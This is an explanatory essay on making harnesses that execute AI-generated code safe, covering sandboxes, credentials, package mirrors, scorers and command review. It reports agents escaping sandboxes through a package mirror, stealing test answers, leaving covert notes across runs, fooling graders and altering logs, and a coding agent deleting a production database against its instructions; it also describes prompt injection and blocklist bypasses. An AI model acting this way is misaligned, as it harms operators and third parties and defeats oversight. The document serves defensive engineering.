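# Running AI-Generated Code in Test Harnesses: Whether It Can Be Made Safe, and Who Is at Fault When It Is Not

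## What a testing harness does when it runs a model's output

A testing harness is software that gives an AI model a task, runs the code or commands the model writes in reply, and usually scores the result. AI laboratories use harnesses to measure what a new model can do. Programmers use much the same software every day in coding agents, which are models run in a loop so they can take many actions towards one goal. In both settings, the computer usually runs the model's output before anyone has read it.

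In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside can reach) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure started a public dispute about whether anyone can run model output safely and who is at fault when something goes wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raised the question of whether testing environments can keep pace with models that find security weaknesses on their own. McKerchar, in *The follow-up to the Hugging Face breach is a disclosure from Anthropic*, written for the security company Sophos, saw mainly a failure of containment and held that thirty-year-old security fundamentals still decide whether containment succeeds. If that is right, the operator, meaning whoever runs the harness, can make it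 safe and bears some responsibility after skipping those fundamentals. But if models are becoming too capable for existing containment, an operator might do everything right and still cause damage.

### One pass through a harness

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a coding benchmark small enough to follow by hand. Each of its 164 problems consists of the opening line of a Python function, a description of what the function should do, and some unit tests, which are short checks that call the function and compare its answer with the right one.

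One problem is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. The harness sends the model the function's opening line and a description. The model returns text, in this case a single line of Python. The harness joins that line to the opening, adds the unit tests underneath, and runs the whole thing with the Python interpreter. It then records "passed", "failed" or "timed out" and goes on to the next problem.

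Until the interpreter starts, the harness is only handling text, and a line that would erase a disk is no more dangerous than the same line printed in a textbook. Once the interpreter runs it, the line can do whatever the operating system allows that process to do. A control meant to prevent harm therefore has to stop the line before it runs or limit what the running process can touch. Later controls can only detect the harm or repair it.

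The scoring method explains why harnesses run so much code. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be right:

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are failures. Two hundred answers to each of 164 problems make 32,800 programs. The documentation for *human-eval*, OpenAI's published harness, includes a sample run that finishes them in about sixteen minutes. A person spending one minute on each program would need about 547 hours.

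HumanEval runs each answer once and doesn't show the model the result, but an agent harness does. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents a working agent in about 60 lines of Python. The program sends the model a task and searches the reply for a marked block of text containing the proposed command. It runs that command in the terminal, adds the output to the conversation and asks the model for its next step, repeating this until the model writes "exit". The program doesn't check whether a command is a good idea before running it, and the only limit on execution is a 30-second timeout. Each command also inherits the program's environment variables, so it can read the API key (the password that gives a program access to a paid service) if the key is stored there, as the tutorial suggests.

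This is a teaching example, but *mini-swe-agent*, which follows the same blueprint, lists Meta, NVIDIA and IBM among its users. Running its commands in a container (a sandbox that separates programs but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel) instead of directly on the user's machine requires replacing one function call with another. The loop works equally well either way, so an operator who has not made the change will not notice the omission from the agent's performance.

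Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the outcome. In a coding test, the agent harness runs the model's commands during the attempt, and the evaluation harness then runs the finished code against the tests. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the grading step.

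### Where the harm comes from

An agent can run a destructive command without anyone intending harm. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to rental businesses, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where a company tests changes before customers see them, when it met a credential that did not match. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent set out to fix this by itself, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. It deleted the data with a single call to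 the company's hosting provider. Disruption lasted more than 30 hours before the company got its data back, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Much of this rests on the founder's own account, but nobody disputes that the agent's instructions prohibited the command and that it ran anyway.

An outsider can also plant the instruction through prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that a model wrongly follows as if its user had written it. The model receives both its user's request and the contents of the files it opens as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction. Coding tests carry this risk because many consist of other people's code. For instance, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified has agents fix reported bugs in popular Python repositories.

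*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes how entrants at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated real vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They attacked through material that they controlled and that an agent would meet in ordinary use, such as a web page or a repository. The rules required an attack to cross a security boundary, so merely making a model produce strange output did not count. Rashidi makes the same distinction. Injection affects what a model decides, but a planted instruction achieves nothing if the surrounding system blocks the resulting action. An outsider's file can also do harm without influencing the model. Anthropic has patched a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious repository extract a user's API keys while the project was loading, before the user had agreed to trust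 it.

The remaining source of harm is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the test's designer did not intend. Some of it is harmless or even welcome. Anthropic describes its model Opus 4.5 finding a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test, which failed the test as written but served the imaginary customer better. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident describes a less welcome case from a training run that May. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, completing a spreadsheet that depended on online files without internet access. The agent reasoned at length, then tried to reach the internet by compromising the internal server that supplied its software packages, but failed. In the July incident, models taking a cybersecurity test took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

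These sources of harm put different demands on a sandbox. A human attacker searches for weaknesses in it, and so does an agent that has run out of permitted ways to finish its task, but a merely buggy program does not. Years of running faulty generated code without trouble are therefore weak evidence that the same sandbox will contain a capable agent.

### What there is to damage

The obvious risk is to the host, the machine that runs the harness. Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 small tests that an operator can run inside a sandbox to find out what code there could do. Among other things, the tests try to delete critical files, fill the disk, obtain administrator rights, shut the system down, and reach the outside world by web request, email or text message. Not every success is a problem; reading the time zone, for example, is usually harmless. They also report anecdotally that individual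 researchers run model-written code directly on personal laptops with few or no protections.

Stored credentials matter because they let damage spread to other systems. When Rabin and colleagues ran their tests on a working installation of Dyff, an open-source framework for assessing AI systems, it did well overall, but they found environment variables exposed to the container that warranted further investigation. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads one shared credential for the package server, so all of them had whatever access it granted.

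A harness should also protect the score, because generated code runs in the same process as the tests and could interfere with them, deliberately or by accident. HumanEval's harness therefore includes a guard function that disables a number of destructive operations while an answer runs. Other projects have copied the function, and All Hands AI warns in its documentation of one copy that it is "NOT a security sandbox". The function stops an answer from interfering with the tests, which is a much more limited task than protecting the computer.

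Finally, running a model's output can affect third parties who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that published a malicious software package to a public registry, which it had misidentified as part of a simulated exercise. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

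### Why the safeguards are off and nobody is reading

AI companies monitor their public models for misuse and run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. They often switch these safeguards off in capability tests, which measure the most a model can do. With a classifier running, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the classifier had blocked the request. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity test without production classifiers to estimate maximal capability, and says it needs such estimates to decide what safeguards a model should have at release.

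Some tests remove more of a model's safeguards than others. The OpenAI models were also made less likely to refuse cybersecurity work. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a Claude model without cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access.

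The argument for switching safeguards off is good, but Anthropic itself says the practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic also believes its ordinary product safeguards would have blocked what its models did in the incidents it reported. So a capability test removes protections that would probably have worked, just when the model's task is to attack something, and leaves only the sandbox to contain the model.

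People could in principle compensate by reading commands before they run, but the HumanEval arithmetic shows why they seldom do. Agents have made this review harder, because each command depends on the result of the one before and a reviewer would have to sit through the entire run. Even review after the run is now automated. When Anthropic widened the search for incidents like its own, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts automatically, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged.

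### From HumanEval to agents

In 2021 Chen and colleagues wrote that executing generated programs poses a security risk, since such programs are often incorrect and the intent behind public code is unknown. They built a sandbox to keep the programs from altering the host, persisting on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. Its main part was gVisor, software that emulates the host's resources so that a container does not use the real ones. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment.

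OpenAI could not make outsiders do the same when it published the harness, so it disabled the line that executes the model's code. Users had to find and re-enable that line themselves, and would see a warning urging them to use a robust security sandbox. A comment beside the line said that overtly malicious code was highly unlikely, but that the code might still do damage by mistake. Five years later, users are still partly responsible for this precaution. The test framework EvalScope lists a sandbox as a requirement for HumanEval, but the sandbox has to be turned on in the command, as it is in EvalScope's example.

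The access a harness gives the model has changed far more. A HumanEval program was a single function that ran for at most a few seconds, without network access. OpenAI's 2026 research environment gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and the ability to install software, with restrictions that varied by workload. Laboratories grant this access because it improves performance. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simple sandbox with internet access and found gains of up to 15.5 percentage points in mathematics, though the weakest model did worse on most subjects. In a chemistry task, one model installed a Java runtime and downloaded a specialist library for converting compound names into molecular structures, without being told to. The team also had to reword the test problems so that models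 could not look up the answers. Cutting off internet access would prevent such lookups, but it would also stop models from downloading useful libraries.

### Unreviewed and uncontained

A model's output is unreviewed if it runs before any person or separate checker has examined it, and uncontained if it can reach things that matter while running. OpenAI's HumanEval runs were unreviewed but well contained. A programmer who approves every command on a personal laptop is running reviewed but uncontained output, so one careless approval can erase the disk. At PocketOS, the command ran without an effective check and could reach live customer data from what was supposed to be a practice area. Either review or containment might have saved the database. Containment also comes in degrees, since even HumanEval's firewall had to let some traffic through.

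Safety and responsibility are also separate questions. Safety is about how likely harm is and which controls reduce it, and experiments can partly settle both. Responsibility depends on who knew what, who controlled the part that failed, and what precautions were reasonable to expect, which is roughly what negligence law covers. A careful operator may still be harmed by a flaw nobody knew about, while a careless one may run code without a sandbox on a laptop for years without incident. Anthropic's three incidents began with a misunderstanding between the company and an outside evaluation partner over whether the test machines had internet access. A court would have to decide who was legally at fault, but Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and explained this as blameless postmortem culture, the engineering habit of repairing a system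 without first deciding whom to blame.

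## The view that a well-built sandbox is enough

Amazon Web Services runs programs for many customers on shared hardware. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, put the traffic at trillions of requests a month. The Firecracker software keeps these programs apart. In its design document, as quoted in Blaxel's *Running RL agents in secure sandboxes*, every guest thread is "considered to be running malicious code". On this view, an AI model is another untrusted customer. Its code may have a mistake, follow a planted instruction or try to cheat the test, but a sandbox that can contain deliberate malware will contain all of these, so the operator doesn't need to know which one occurred.

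McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, applies this reasoning to the Hugging Face breach. The agents exploited flaws, stole credentials and reused them to get further in, much as human intruders do, so McKerchar recommends the same three disciplines against both. Defenders should block the techniques that many exploits share, so that the same control applies to known and unknown flaws. They should guard identity, since a stolen password works equally well for a person and a program. They should also allow fewer paths between a sensitive environment and the internet, which leaves fewer flaws worth finding. Sophos sells defences of this kind, but OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own failure. It still considers isolation, strong authentication and least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) vital, but warns against assuming that any single control is fully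 robust.

The controls have to sit where the agent cannot change them. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, argues that people use agents because they are flexible, so making them safe by constraining how they reason also makes them less useful. A fixed boundary outside the agent avoids that trade-off. Microsoft also argues for controls outside the agent, because a control within its reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that a coding tool can inspect a command before starting it, but cannot monitor what another program does once the command launches it. Operating system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

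Anyone who relies on this view assumes that the sandbox's boundary will hold and that the openings left in it won't lead to harm. The second assumption is easier to overlook because most of the engineering effort goes into the boundary.

### What each layer stops

A container is a group of ordinary processes whose view of the machine is limited by the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel features called namespaces give the group its own view of files, users, processes and network connections. Filters can also block some system calls, which are a program's requests for the kernel to do things like open a file or send data. The remaining calls go directly to the host's kernel, where a bug can let code escape the container. One Linux bug, Dirty Cow, let ordinary programs take control of system memory through interfaces that the kernel exposes on purpose.

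The software that starts containers can fail too. Rashidi describes a since-patched flaw in runc, a widely used container launcher, that let a specially crafted container reach the host's files. Operators also weaken containers by giving them elevated privileges. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran this way.

gVisor, which OpenAI used for HumanEval, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and carries it out with its own independently written code, which is unlikely to share Linux's bugs. The Sentry itself can make only a small set of calls to the host. Someone who takes over the Sentry is therefore still confined, and an escape usually requires several exploits in a chain, as gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains.

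gVisor offers little defence against side channels, which are attacks that infer secrets from the physical behaviour of a shared processor. Nor can it protect a vulnerable service that the program is allowed to contact. Its developers warn that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

A microVM gives the code its own complete kernel, running on virtual hardware that the processor keeps separate from the host. Code that defeats this kernel controls only the virtual machine and must then attack the software that runs it. Engineers long considered virtual machines too slow for short tasks. In a blog post also called *Firecracker* (2021), a programmer describes waiting about a minute for a rented virtual machine to start, and at least about 20 seconds with the emulator QEMU. Firecracker's specification allows at most 125 milliseconds from the start request to the guest's first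 process. According to slides by Amazon Web Services (2019), one host can launch 150 microVMs a second, each with a memory overhead below 5 MB.

Some risks remain. Firecracker's developers say it is secure only if the host is configured well, and *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* found that certain side channels still leak data between customers whose programs share a processor core. A harness operator can avoid most of that exposure by keeping secrets off the machines that run untrusted code.

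Specialists disagree about whether gVisor or a virtual machine provides stronger isolation. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. gVisor's developers reply that the code emulating a virtual machine's devices can be more complex than a system call, so virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer. Published research doesn't settle the matter. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark. Both camps agree that running hostile code directly on the host's kernel is the weakest option, and an operator can act on that before the dispute is resolved.

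A sandbox also needs to limit resource use, because a program that fills the disk or occupies every processor can stop a machine without escaping the sandbox. Linux can cap the memory and processor time that a group of processes uses, and a timeout ends a run that goes on too long. These limits don't prevent harm that takes little time or computation, such as the single request that deleted PocketOS's database.

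The last layer is disposal. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) describes a Google service in which the code sees a read-only view of the installed files and writes its changes to temporary memory, which disappears when the run ends. In Google's demonstration, the service started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average latency of 500 milliseconds. Disposal prevents one task from making changes that could harm the next, and it keeps old credentials and code from piling up where a later intruder could find them. But it cannot retrieve data that has already left the sandbox or restore a database on someone else's server.

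### Credentials, network access and indirect paths

A perfect microVM would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent held a credential that the hosting company accepted. A sandbox does not stop an agent from reaching whatever its credentials open. NVIDIA therefore advises starting each sandbox with few credentials or none and adding only what the current task needs, preferably through a broker, a separate program that issues short-lived tokens on request. A stolen token then opens little and soon expires. Hugging Face had done the opposite with some of its keys. Softcat's *When AI attacks, the basics still matter* notes that, by Hugging Face's own account of the breach, a single stored secret contained 136 production keys and one group of containers could read it.

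Even a narrow credential allows any action within its scope. To address this, Brooker would route all outside actions through a single gateway that enforces fixed rules. If the gateway permits one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the operator can calculate the worst possible loss (every order refunded once, in full) without predicting anything about the model.

A harness can limit network access in a similar way through default-deny egress, which blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on a short list. This stops code from sending stolen data to an arbitrary server or letting an outsider take control remotely. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers the code can use to look up website addresses, since the lookups can carry data out. Every destination on the list needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox, because a permitted service may be able to reach places the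 sandbox cannot.

A package mirror is a clear example. It is an internal server that supplies copies of packages, the code written by other people that programmers use to build software. OpenAI used one so that its sandboxes would not have to contact public registries directly. But a mirror that fetches missing packages on demand needs its own internet connection, and anyone who can make it fetch something else has internet access too, even though the sandbox's own rules remain intact. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet and the agent then got out by exploiting the mirror. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) notes that the mirror was on the sandbox's list of permitted destinations.

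The mirror also connected runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The shared login let agents write to the mirror as well as read from it, and from May they used it to leave one another notes, which required no software flaw. Shared caches carry the same risk, because if one run can write what another reads, the two can exchange messages, or the first can corrupt the second's files.

In early July, after agents had compromised the mirror and caused an outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Within days the agents found another way to leave notes and a different flaw that let them reach the internet. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the mirror still connected the sandboxes to the outside world.

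Indirect paths also upset the usual arithmetic of layered defence. Suppose that three barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If a single service can defeat all three, the chance is at least as high as the chance that this service fails, which might still be one in a hundred. OpenAI's mirror undermined both the network boundary and the separation between runs, so those two protections were never really independent. Since the incident, the company has called for overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

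### Keeping the scorer and the answers outside

A test harness also has to keep its answers hidden from the agent being tested. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but was not supposed to see. It found a way to write files to where the original was stored, gained access to the program, and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. No one outside was harmed, but the result no longer measured the skill OpenAI was trying to teach.

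The remedy is to keep the trusted parts of the harness outside the agent's sandbox. Agent Sandbox, a project for running isolated code on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), uses this design for training. The program directing the run stays outside and passes each generated command to a separate sandbox protected by gVisor.

Scoring can work the same way. When the agent has finished, the harness copies the agent's files into a fresh sandbox and runs them on the test inputs, then compares the outputs with the correct answers on another machine. The answers never enter the sandbox, and the submitted program cannot change the verdict.

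The scorer must still treat the sandbox's output as untrusted, particularly if the grader is a model that cleverly worded output could mislead. OpenAI found that its models had printed output designed to fool automated graders and had tried to inject code into the evaluator's container. The models also tried to alter their own message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

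### One bad package in two configurations

Suppose that a benchmark gives an agent 500 bugs to fix in Python projects and that the agent has to install packages along the way. An operator could build the harness in either of these ways:

| | Weak configuration | Strong configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Container on a shared host, with administrator rights | gVisor or a microVM, with an ordinary user's rights |
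| Packages | Mirror that fetches anything from the public registry on request | Fixed collection, copied in advance to a read-only server with no internet connection |
| Credentials | Model API key and a shared mirror login, both readable by the agent | None; the harness calls the model from outside |
| Other network access | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hidden tests | In a folder in the same container | On a separate scoring machine |
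| After each task | Same container serves the next task | Harness destroys the sandbox |

The weak version doesn't look reckless, since it blocks direct internet access, but it can still let in a hostile program. If the agent mistypes a package's name and a criminal has registered the misspelling on the public registry, installing that package can run code the criminal wrote.

In the weak configuration, the mirror has no copy of the package, so it downloads one. The package's installer can read the model API key and, if it can get the key out of the container, run up charges on the operator's account. It can use the mirror login to store the key on the mirror. If the login permits changes to existing packages, the installer can also tamper with one that the remaining tasks will use. It can open the hidden tests and fake a pass, and because the container stays in service, anything it leaves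 behind will still be there for the next task. If the host's kernel has a flaw, the installer could take over the machine and every other run on it. If the mirror has a flaw, the installer could also get out through the mirror's internet connection.

In the strong configuration, the misspelt name isn't in the collection, so the installation fails and the agent sees an error message. It is more serious if the operator unknowingly copied a malicious package into the collection. The installer then runs but finds no credentials and no route to the internet. It can damage the project the agent is working on, spoil that one result out of 500, and use up the sandbox's allowance of processor time. It can also print text that misleads the agent, which is confined to the same sandbox. To do more, it would have to break through gVisor or the microVM, or take over the package server, which has no outside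 connection.

The malicious package from Anthropic's test caused real damage of the kind the weak configuration allows. One of the 15 systems that installed it belonged to a security company, whose scanner routinely installs new packages to analyse them. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* how the code took credentials from the scanner and used them to move through the company's network. The code could not have moved through the network this way if the scanner had held no credentials.

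The strong configuration requires someone to work out in advance which packages the tasks need. This takes time, but it also makes the benchmark more reliable. Tencent's engineers run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. For Java projects that use the build tool Maven, they recommend filling local package stores beforehand because live downloads time out or fail (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026, *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*).

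### Testing a sandbox before use

A configuration file records what an operator intended, which may differ from what the sandbox allows. McKerchar suggests assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the operator has proved that the containment prevents it. To look for that proof, an operator can use SandboxEval, the set of 51 tests by Rabin and colleagues. Nineteen tests cover what code can learn about the system and its files, 17 cover whether it can change files or permissions, eight cover outside communication, and seven cover dangerous operations such as shutting the machine down.

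Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on a working installation of the assessment framework Dyff, whose design resembles the strong configuration above. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources and read-only copies of the data. It blocks all network traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. Every attempt to communicate with the outside failed, as did all seven dangerous operations. Code could write only to a directory for temporary files and to one that mainly holds information about its own running processes.

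The main exception was the exposed environment variables, which included keys, internet addresses and cryptographic hashes. On an ordinary research laptop, by comparison, every attempt to communicate with the outside succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The laptop results also served as a control for the communication tests, because they confirmed that the tests could detect an open route when there was one.

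Rabin and colleagues often checked only whether code had permission to do something harmful, without doing it, to avoid wrecking a badly configured system. They call the results useful indications, not guarantees. The suite also covers known actions and does not look for new flaws. Its communication tests check for direct routes out, so a sandbox could pass them all even if its package mirror offers an indirect route. An operator therefore needs to list every service the sandbox can contact and run similar checks from each of them.

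Agents can find things that a fixed list misses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside connection was through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute and worked out the operator's full name, part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research. Some of the clues came from domain names in network settings and security certificates. The agent did not escape, but an attacker could use such information to plan an escape. AISI has also built SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of deliberately flawed containers.

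A sandbox that passes every test can become insecure within days because someone has changed a setting elsewhere in the system. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to try to break the guarantees their security depends on.

### Whether strict isolation spoils the test

Operators who resist strict sandboxing have practical reasons. If a sandbox breaks ordinary software, slows every run or removes tools the agent would normally have, the agent's scores may be a poor guide to how it performs in real use.

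The evidence on compatibility is reassuring. Tan and colleagues compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding cases. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, the gVisor figure rose to 86.91%. Many apparent failures of the sandbox turned out to be faults in the tests. One Android project kept failing under gVisor because two parts of its build interfered with each other, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container.

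An average can still hide failures in a small benchmark. All 89 cases in terminal-bench2 passed in ordinary containers, but two still failed under gVisor after the fixes. That difference of more than two percentage points could change a model's ranking, so an operator should run cases with known results in both environments before publishing scores.

Speed matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model makes huge numbers of attempts and learns from the ones that earn a reward. According to *NitroBox*, creating, running and resetting containers takes up a significant share of this process. The paper attributes much of the delay to centralised management software and to features that training doesn't need, which engineers can remove without weakening the boundary. Rashidi describes another system, DeltaBox, which restores a sandbox to an earlier state in a few milliseconds by saving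 only what has changed. For ordinary agents, NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the wait for the model's reply.

Realism is harder to preserve. Cheng and colleagues found that models scored higher in a sandbox with internet access, so a sealed test can understate what a model could do with normal tools. However, AISI separately controls which tools a model may use, how strongly it is isolated from the host and what network access it has, so operators can still run a test that needs the web behind a strong barrier to the host.

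OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. An operator who seals a sandbox should therefore check that the task can still be completed inside it, because the restriction may otherwise encourage the probing it was meant to contain.

Some jobs can't be done without dangerous access. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* acknowledges that people want agents that can read their private data, understand outside material and take action, and that this conflicts with confining the agents. An agent that maintains live databases needs a credential for them. The operator can limit the credential to certain databases, issue it for only an hour and keep recoverable backups elsewhere. But if the job includes deleting old databases, the sandbox has to allow deletions, and it can't detect when the agent has picked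 the wrong database.

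## The view that every instruction should be checked or restricted before it runs

A sandbox treats every action within its limits alike. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an agent that has followed a planted instruction can send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar cases from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. As at PocketOS, the agents already had the access they needed.

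An operator who accepts this argument can have a person or a program judge each action as it comes up, or can build the harness so that the agent cannot request most harmful actions.

### Asking a person

In its manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a command or file change and waits for an answer. If the user refuses, the command doesn't run, and the agent has to try something else or stop.

The difficulty with asking people to approve every command is that they stop reading the commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests either that they read plans more closely than commands or that plans give them more to disagree with. *Design Patterns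 for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) adds that many commands are hard for non-experts to understand, and that an attacker can make a harmful one look innocuous.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn off the protection. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same habit among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One settings file inside OpenAI always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without the restrictions.

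Test harnesses usually run with nobody present to approve instructions. Human approval therefore suits consequential steps that are rare enough for a person to keep taking them seriously, such as giving a run access to a new outside service.

### Lists of commands

The harness compares the text of each proposed command with a list of patterns, then runs the command, blocks it or asks the user. This check takes almost no compute and, unlike human review, isn't affected by fatigue.

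A list of forbidden commands is the weaker version of this approach because it checks a command's wording, not its effect. A shell, the program that takes typed commands, offers many ways to write the same instruction, and a short Python program can delete a folder without using the shell's deletion command. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around a list and a sandbox tests whether they work. Its developers collected 1,709 real lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An agent can find one of these bypasses without hostile intent, since another wording is an obvious thing to try if the first command fails and the task still seems to require the deletion.

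A list of allowed commands is safer by default because it blocks anything its author forgot, so an omission causes delay rather than data loss. Its weakness is entries that are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed anything passed to an interpreter such as Python. Since the agent can write the Python program itself, such a rule allows nearly everything.

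OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrower rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. Even this rule may allow more than it appears to, because an agent that can edit the tests can decide what the command does.

### Models that read and models that review

A classifier can check what enters the agent's context or what the agent tries to do. Claude Code's auto mode does both. A probe scans web pages, files and command output before the agent receives them. If some text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning but still passes the text along. The probe cannot block actions, so it helps only if the agent heeds the warning.

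The second classifier is a separate model that examines a proposed action before it runs and can block it. It does not review file reads, file searches or edits inside the project folder, which a user can usually undo. It does review shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere, unless a narrow rule already allows them. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons about them.

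This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. But if the agent then proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. It therefore relies heavily on what the user asked for, and its rules require it to interpret requests strictly. For instance, it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question that doesn't authorise a change.

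After a refusal, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer path without working around the block. Claude Code brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When it runs unattended, as it would in many harnesses, the program ends instead.

Codex's auto-review lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and has a second agent review requests to go beyond it, such as contacting a blocked website or editing files outside the permitted folders. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

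The Codex reviewer receives more evidence than Anthropic's classifier, including the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands, and it can look up missing facts. This lets it check where a job number came from, but it also exposes it to instructions planted in the command output. Neither design is clearly better for every harness. Keeping command output away from the reviewer suits a benchmark full of strangers' code, while an agent maintaining a company's own servers may need a reviewer that can examine the details.

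When Codex refuses an action, it also returns a reason and a warning against workarounds. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry and may still deny it.

Both companies say their reviewers make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on auto-review to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since the model could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

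### The gap between checking and running

Even a correct review cannot ensure safety if the code changes before it runs. Suppose a reviewer reads a script, finds it harmless and approves the command that starts it. If another process changes the script before it starts, the computer runs code the reviewer never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Claude Code had a flaw of this general kind. Rashidi reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. Browser agents have a similar problem because a web page can change between the agent's decision to click and the click itself. In a study Rashidi describes, several countermeasures together reduced such flaws only from 12% of agents' runs to 8%.

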